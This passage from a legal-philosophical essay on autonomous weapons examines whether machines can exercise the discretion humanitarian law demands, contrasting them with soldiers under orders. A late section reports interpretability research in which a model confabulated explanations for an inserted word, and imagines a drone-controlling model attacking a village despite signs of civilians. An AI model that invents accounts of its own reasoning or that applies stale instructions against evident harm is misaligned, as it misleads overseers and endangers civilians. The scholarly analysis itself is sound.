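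Lieblich replies that a weapon people can significantly adjust up to the last minute may not be autonomous at all. The Pentagon's 2012 definition, however, which Schmitt (2013) adopts in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Lieblich's argument may therefore not apply to some weapons that the American military calls autonomous, provided the supervisor has time to look at what the weapon is about to hit.

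Corn opposes a ban, but his account of the commander's position supports Lieblich's argument. A commander shapes soldiers through training, discipline and example, but she has no comparable influence over an autonomous weapon and must "essentially take on faith" that it will comply with the law. Corn compares the weapon to a replacement soldier straight out of basic training, though even that soldier soon picks up the habits of the unit. He concludes that compliance has to be secured mainly during development and procurement. He would require an army to have more confidence in the weapon than in a soldier before fielding it, and would extend a form of command responsibility to the officials who approve it. These measures might well produce better weapons and leave fewer crimes unpunished, but Lieblich's objection would remain, because they would move most of the legal judgement to the stage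 furthest from the people under attack.

### The dilemma put to commanders

Lieblich does not think the commander who launches the weapon supplies the missing discretion either. She probably cannot predict how a sophisticated weapon will behave, and people tend to rely heavily on computers. He argues that a weapon whose behavior she can foresee exactly is too simple to meet the complex standards of humanitarian law.

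The claim about simple weapons wrongly assumes that the weapon itself must apply the law. In Schmitt's example, an army could lawfully send a weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians against a tank formation in a remote desert, because the commander has made the distinction by choosing the place. The claim about sophisticated weapons overstates how much foresight a commander needs. She does not have to know which tank the weapon will hit if she has good reason to believe that it will hit only tanks. The question in *Bombs, Bots* is therefore whether a weapon is "predictable enough for a particular mission". The dilemma remains in a crowded city, where a simple weapon would kill civilians and a complex one might act in ways its user did not expect.

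Several lawyers would deal with this by setting limits. Robin Geiss, one of the editors of the 2016 volume, told the same Geneva meeting that a state's duty to reduce risk grows with the danger, from low for a robot in a predetermined area without people to very high in a complex, fast-changing city. Cook's *Taming Killer Robots* proposes judging human control by time, geography and discernment.

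Limits on time and place can meet much of Lieblich's objection. If the operator had confined the drone to the orchard and given it three minutes, the commander's information from 14:00 would hardly have been out of date by 14:08, and Lieblich's own reasoning about shells implies that the commander would not need to decide again. Limiting the drone to this particular crew would also mean that somebody had at least considered these people, which is not the case if it may attack any mortar crew it finds. The tightest limits, however, take away most of the autonomy. Schmitt classes a "fire and forget" missile, which locks onto a target the pilot has identified, as only semi-autonomous. Armies want autonomous weapons partly because they can search a wide area for a long time, and Lieblich's argument applies best to those uses.

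### Freezing and rescue robots

Another suggestion is to program the weapon to freeze in situations too complex for it. Lieblich replies that judging a situation to be complex is itself a substantive decision that requires discretion. For example, if the drone misclassifies the medics in the orchard as gunners, nothing in the scene will cause it to stop.

But engineers can reverse the default, so that the weapon holds fire unless it detects a narrow set of conditions. Schmitt and Thurnher describe a weapon that calculates its doubt about a target and holds fire when that doubt exceeds a set level. *Bombs, Bots* describes a conservative program that treats doubtful people as civilians until there is conclusive evidence that they are taking part in the fighting. Neither weapon has to recognise complexity, and more of their mistakes would spare people. A rule to hold fire also binds discretion,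 but the people it spares have no reason to complain. Lieblich's reply still applies when the conditions are met but the situation is not what it seems, as with the medics. Careful programming can make such cases rarer without eliminating them.

Lieblich also tests his argument on a robot that rescues people from dangerous places, asking whether its owners could arm it to protect itself. Killing a person merely to save a machine would amount to killing in defence of property, which he rejects, so the justification would have to come from the people awaiting rescue. Someone who tries to destroy a robot on its way to a rescue is in effect killing the person in need of it, and force against the attacker could count as defending somebody else. Lieblich accepts this in theory but thinks real cases require significant discretion. A man throwing bricks at the robot may want the trapped person dead,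 or he may think the machine is a bomb. The problem then becomes part of the very controversial question of whether autonomous weapons could do police work.

### Authorisation given in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Devitt proposes a formal procedure for deciding in advance. Some engagements are too fast for a person to follow, and others are so slow that attention drifts. Because careful deliberation cannot be hurried, commanders would do it before launch, in simulations that slow down a missile attack or speed up a long undersea patrol. The commander would work through possible situations with lawyers, engineers and other specialists, then sign an "advance control directive" setting out the authorised missions, the conditions in which the weapon may operate, the risks the commander accepts and who is responsible for what. The weapon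 would keep records for later review.

This would be clearly better than trusting the weapon without evidence. A team preparing the orchard attack might have simulated a surrender and the arrival of medics, then changed the program or decided not to use the drone. A commander who had signed such a document would also find it hard to blame the engineers.

Devitt takes the idea from advance care directives, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. She acknowledges a "wealth of evidence" that these documents often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change rapidly and discussing every possibility beforehand is very hard. She also cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan in phases nearly led the British to disaster. She replies that people can limit machines more tightly than they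 can limit other people, so it may be possible to plan ahead for a small set of functions. She notes that the machine will be incapable of "changing its mind" about what the commander authorised. This inability makes the commander's responsibility easier to trace, but it is the reason for objecting to the weapon under the rule against fettering.

The medical comparison also leaves out the doctors and relatives who interpret a patient's directive when something unforeseen happens, and who therefore still exercise discretion at the last moment. A patient also signs the directive for herself, while the mortar crew has not agreed to anything. Devitt does not promote any particular use of autonomous weapons, but argues that any justified use ought to have a directive explaining why it is justified. This leaves open whether a state may attack people under instructions that nobody can reconsider.

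## Whether soldiers exercise discretion and machines cannot

Armies also give their soldiers instructions in advance and train them to carry these out without arguing. *The Soldier as an Autonomous Weapon* (2020), a reply to Lieblich and Benvenisti by Or Bassok, then a law lecturer at Nottingham, builds on this fact. Bassok argues that the whole point of an order is to spare the soldier who receives it from exercising administrative discretion. If he is right, Lieblich and Benvenisti are comparing autonomous weapons with soldiers who exercise this discretion, which armies try to train soldiers not to do.

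### What an order excludes

Bassok takes his account of orders from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who thought that some reasons, which he called "exclusionary", rule out acting on certain other reasons. In an example from Raz's *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), an officer orders a soldier to seize a tradesman's van, and a friend gives the soldier good arguments against doing it. The soldier replies that it is not his job to weigh them against the order, even if the friend is right. If he had merely wanted to take the van so he could get home sooner, the tradesman's loss would have counted against taking it.

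The exclusion has limits, and Raz's soldier would refuse to commit an atrocity. In many countries the law sets the limit at manifestly unlawful orders, so a soldier who commits a crime under orders may have a defence unless the order was plainly criminal. Bassok argues that soldiers can recognise such an order without applying the tests of administrative law. They may be revolted by it, as he had argued in *Missing in Action* (2016). He concludes that the difference between soldiers and machines lies in emotion.

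Bassok's main example is from October 1956, when the commander of an Israeli border police battalion ordered his men to kill anyone who broke a curfew in a group of Arab villages inside Israel. In Kafr Qasim they killed 43 people, by Bassok's count. In nearby Kafr Bara, Sergeant Lampert passed the order on to his men, then met a boy with his sheep and an old man with a wagon and let both go home. The court that tried the killers found that Lampert's "inhibitions and human emotions" had overcome the order, and that he had not been exercising discretion in carrying it out. Another officer, Captain Levi, testified that the order had seemed logical in the briefing room and became hard once he saw the people.

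The case is less clear-cut than Bassok's conclusion suggests. Several officers changed the order before the curfew began and before they had met any villagers, which looks more like judgement than revulsion. A dissenting judge attributed the difference between the villages to circumstances such as better roads. Reason and emotion are also hard to separate in what Levi did. In *Double Elevation*, Kalpouzos (2020) argues for a law of war that depends on judgement made in the situation, including emotion and imagination. On that view, Levi's distress was how he came to consider the people in front of him, as Lieblich and Benvenisti want officials to do.

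Emotion would also distinguish soldiers from machines only in some kinds of fighting. Bassok himself stresses that revulsion usually depends on seeing the victims directly, and he quotes Israeli pilots who compared their attacks to video games. If so, a pilot who bombs a building from several kilometres away feels little of the revulsion that is supposed to distinguish soldiers from machines.

### Can Lieblich and Benvenisti answer?

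One answer is that the duty falls mainly on commanders. Lieblich places it on "the commander (and subordinates)", so a state might comply through an officer who is watching the attack, even if the gunner merely obeys. But defenders of autonomous weapons can argue that the officer's judgement may also be enough when a machine replaces the gunner. Lieblich would then have to rely on his separate claim that commanders cannot predict what a sophisticated weapon will do.

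A better answer is that orders exclude only some reasons. An order to destroy a mortar in an orchard excludes the gunner's opinion on whether the orchard is worth attacking, but not the fact that the mortar's crew has its hands up. The officer who gave the order could not have known that, and expects the gunner to notice. Many orders leave much more to soldiers' judgment. A platoon told to clear a house, for example, has to work out who is inside and which of them are dangerous. Raz's theory allows for this because an exclusionary reason excludes only the reasons within its scope.

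Some military routines, though, leave soldiers hardly any room for discretion. Bassok describes an Israeli practice of striking rocket launchers from the air within one minute of a launch, before the crews could hide them. The operator had no time to consider whether the attack was legal and relied entirely on prior authorisation. Lieblich and Benvenisti should regard this as bound discretion even though a person fired the missile. Their argument therefore counts against some human conduct too, which is consistent but weakens any claim that autonomous weapons are uniquely unlawful.

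Bassok also relies heavily on rules about when courts excuse soldiers. A court may excuse a frightened young soldier for following an unlawful order and still find that the state broke the law. Bassok accepts that whether a soldier must obey and whether he will have a defence are separate questions, but considers the difference meaningless to a soldier who has just received an order. The difference is very important to Lieblich and Benvenisti's argument, however, because their claim is about the state's duties.

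Bassok's last argument supposes that military lawyers checked every order against administrative law before anyone carried it out. He thinks Lieblich and Benvenisti would then have to say that soldiers and machines no longer differed, although a soldier could still be appalled by an order the lawyers had approved. He has in mind a procedure that Israeli army lawyers approved between 2002 and 2005, under which soldiers asked a Palestinian resident to walk up to a neighbour's house and tell a wanted man inside to come out. Israel's Supreme Court eventually ruled it illegal, but a soldier could have seen on the first day that it was wrong, since the resident might be shot. However, a lawyer's clearance is itself a decision made in advance. The duty Lieblich describes lasts until the moment of attack, so the soldier at the door would still have to consider things the lawyer at headquarters had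 not.

### Soldiers as they are

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at Copenhagen, argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics of these weapons imagine a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his anger and does what he intends. Decades of psychology show that people are not like this, least of all in combat. A soldier who expects an ambush will tend to notice whatever seems to confirm it, and may mistake a farmer's shovel for a rifle. Training has had some success in reducing such biases in simple tasks, but there is much less evidence that it works for complicated ones. Heller concludes that autonomous weapons will in time comply with humanitarian law better than soldiers ever have.

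He agrees with Lieblich and Benvenisti that autonomous weapons do not decide anything and only execute targeting rules that people gave them. He infers that a person has made the decision to kill and that no necessary decision is missing, while Lieblich and Benvenisti infer that the person made it too early.

Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that they know of no critic whose argument depends on soldiers being good. The laws of war were written for people, with their flaws and limits in mind, and a machine does not fit those laws just because it scores better on an object recognition test. They also object that Heller compares real soldiers with imagined machines. Actual targeting systems work from incomplete and sometimes unsuitable data, and armies value them largely for speed and volume.

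The core of Lieblich and Benvenisti's argument withstands Heller's evidence. The law can require a tired sergeant to look again before firing, and hold him to account if he does not, because he is able to do so even if tired sergeants often fail. The evidence counts more strongly against the claim that discretion produces better decisions, since that claim is about how people actually perform. It is also a reason to hesitate before describing the soldier's attention as a benefit to the person attacked, because a man shot by a panicking soldier who saw only movement received no more individual consideration than he would have if a sensor had triggered the shot.

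### The freedom to hold fire

Shany and Shereshevsky's position in *Programmed to Obey* requires even less of soldiers. They argue that soldiers can decline to kill for any reason, including one they could not explain, because the law of war never requires an attack on a legitimate target.

The article's main illustration is a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, cited through Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to Spain to shoot fascists, and shooting this one would have been lawful. He did not fire, partly because a man holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow-creature". He adds that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed.

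Bassok could use this story as evidence that emotion matters. Shany and Shereshevsky use it as evidence that choice matters, so they don't have to weigh soldiers' pity against their cruelty. They think the possibility of a different outcome matters to both sides, because the soldier remains more than a part in a machine and the person targeted can still hope to be spared. They also worry that, although armies rarely attack every target the law allows, a force of autonomous weapons might come close to doing so.

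Openness alone may not be worth so much. If engineers programmed a drone to spare one lawful target in ten at random, everyone below it would have some reason to hope, but few people would think this restored anybody's dignity. Dignity seems to depend on whether somebody could spare the target for a reason, which brings Shany and Shereshevsky closer to Lieblich and Benvenisti than their emphasis on mere choice suggests. The two accounts still differ, because a soldier who could hold fire but never considers it would satisfy Shany and Shereshevsky but fail in his duty according to Lieblich and Benvenisti.

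Orders also limit a soldier's discretion. International law lets the attacking side choose whether to fire, but a soldier whose officer orders him to fire may be punished for refusing. Nobody had ordered Orwell to shoot that particular man. The freedom not to fire often belongs to the chain of command, and a commander can exercise some of it by not launching the drone.

Shany and Shereshevsky concede that if autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering, that could outweigh the value of choice. They also concede that the argument would be somewhat weaker if a weapon were built to hold fire in the way people sometimes do, although they note that its mercy would itself be programmed. They saw few signs that any state planned to build such a weapon.

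### Why metacognition is the test

Lieblich and Benvenisti also concede that their conclusion applies to autonomous weapons only as long as the weapons lack metacognition, the ability to examine their own reasoning. This condition follows from what they mean by discretion. An official applying a policy must be able to notice when it makes no sense in a particular case, which requires her to examine her own reasoning as well as the policy's application. A machine that can only follow its rule cannot assess whether following it is a mistake. The chapter draws here on Barth and Arnold's 1999 article about artificial intelligence and administrative discretion, published in a public administration journal.

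Lieblich also describes autonomous weapons as following "predetermined algorithms", which fits the software of 1999 better than today's. Engineers now train much image-recognition software on examples, without writing a rule for each kind of target. The objection still applies, because the trained system is fixed before the attack unless somebody updates it. It may even be stronger, because nobody chose the exact point at which a trained system starts to classify a medic as a gunner, whereas the £25 limit in *British Oxygen* was chosen by an official who could defend it.

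### What current models can monitor

Researchers can now test, at least partly, whether machines lack metacognition. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic recorded a model's internal activity for a particular concept, then inserted the same pattern while the model was dealing with something unrelated. He asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what it was about. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings.

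In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into a model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually said the word was a mistake. When he also inserted the matching pattern into the model's earlier activity, it tended to accept the word as its own and invent an explanation. Its answers therefore depended partly on its internal state. This is a limited kind of self-monitoring, and Lindsey could easily mislead it.

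OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) has figures on a simpler ability, declining to answer when unsure. On a set of hard factual questions, the model o4-mini declined 1% and got 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong, while answering nearly as many correctly. So developers can make a model much better at declining when unsure. But more than half of the newer model's answers were wrong, and a weapon with that record would be intolerable. Both companies have since released stronger models, and these figures are not a limit on what machines can do.

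Declining a hard question is also different from noticing that an instruction no longer fits the situation. Suppose a model controls a drone, and its instructions list a village as evacuated. The camera then shows washing on the lines and smoke from a chimney. The model might detect both and attack anyway, because its instructions did not allow for villagers still being there. Lieblich and Benvenisti worry about this failure, and a model that does well on factual questions could still be prone to it. Soldiers can fail in the same way, by explaining away whatever does not fit the briefing.

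Lindsey and OpenAI tested large general-purpose models, but the software in a deployed weapon usually has a much narrower task. Heller describes the Russian Lancet drone as circling a set area and then engaging a preselected target without human intervention, though he notes that operators normally supervise it and that outsiders cannot be sure it has ever attacked fully autonomously. A weapon may hold fire because its software is unsure whether an object is a tank, but discretion requires doubt about whether attacking the tank still makes sense. Progress in language models would make Lieblich and Benvenisti's condition easier to meet only if armies used comparable models to control weapons.

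Even excellent self-monitoring might not amount to discretion in law. *Exercising Cognitive Agency* (2025), from HLS PILAC, a Harvard Law School programme on armed conflict, argues that only human beings can carry out a state's duties under humanitarian law, and that they must do so through a conscientious and intentional operation of mind. On this view, the duty would not fall on a machine even if it could revise its plans better than any officer. Lieblich and Benvenisti's wording implies instead that a machine with true discretion might lawfully make the final decision. Adopting the Harvard position would make their argument more durable, but they would then need the kind of moral premise they hoped to avoid, to explain why being human matters once a machine can do everything they say discretion consists of.

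### Approving a machine's targets

Armies already use software that recommends targets, but these systems are not autonomous weapons because a person approves each strike. Lieblich asks that human beings make "final targeting decisions", and an officer who clicks a button to approve a strike has formally made one.

That form can be rather empty when the operator has little time. Schwarz and Renic quote an account of systems such as the American Project Maven in which an operator could sign off on as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds without pauses. An official who refused 80 pension applications an hour on a computer's advice would have trouble persuading a court that she had considered them, even if she had signed every letter.

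Shany and Shereshevsky nevertheless see an important difference between an operator who defers to software and an autonomous weapon. The operator can still formally refuse, so deferring is her choice. They compare her to a soldier under heavy pressure from his comrades, whom the law still holds responsible for his actions. This comparison supports their argument, which needs only the possibility of refusal, but it doesn't support Lieblich and Benvenisti's, which requires the operator to actually consider a person's case.

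How far people defer to computers is uncertain. Lieblich calls the tendency to rely on them "well documented", again citing Barth and Arnold, but the newer studies collected in *Programmed to Obey* have mixed results. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) gave members of the public a surveillance identification task. Participants trusted a highly trained person more than a highly trained AI, but a poorly trained AI more than a poorly trained person, and familiarity with AI made them more likely to rely on it. Christopher Whyte (2023) studied decisions in cyber conflict and found that people were more willing to rely on AI when it assisted human intelligence work than when it was the only basis for acting. In a 2022 study by Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg, national security experts were less likely to start military action when an AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had.

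None of these findings concerns an operator who approves a strike every 45 seconds, and people who hesitate in a survey may behave differently on a long shift. Shany and Shereshevsky say that researchers have not studied the question thoroughly. They imagine a commander in intense fighting whose software reports that a residential building contains a weapons cache and, with certainty, no civilians. Her approval would count as discretion in Lieblich and Benvenisti's sense only if she could check that report, had enough time to do so, and was really able to act on what she found. An approval rate alone would not show whether operators exercise discretion, since an operator who accepts every recommendation may be inattentive or may have very accurate software. A more informative test would be to give operators some recommendations that are wrong in ways they could detect, and count how many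 they reject.
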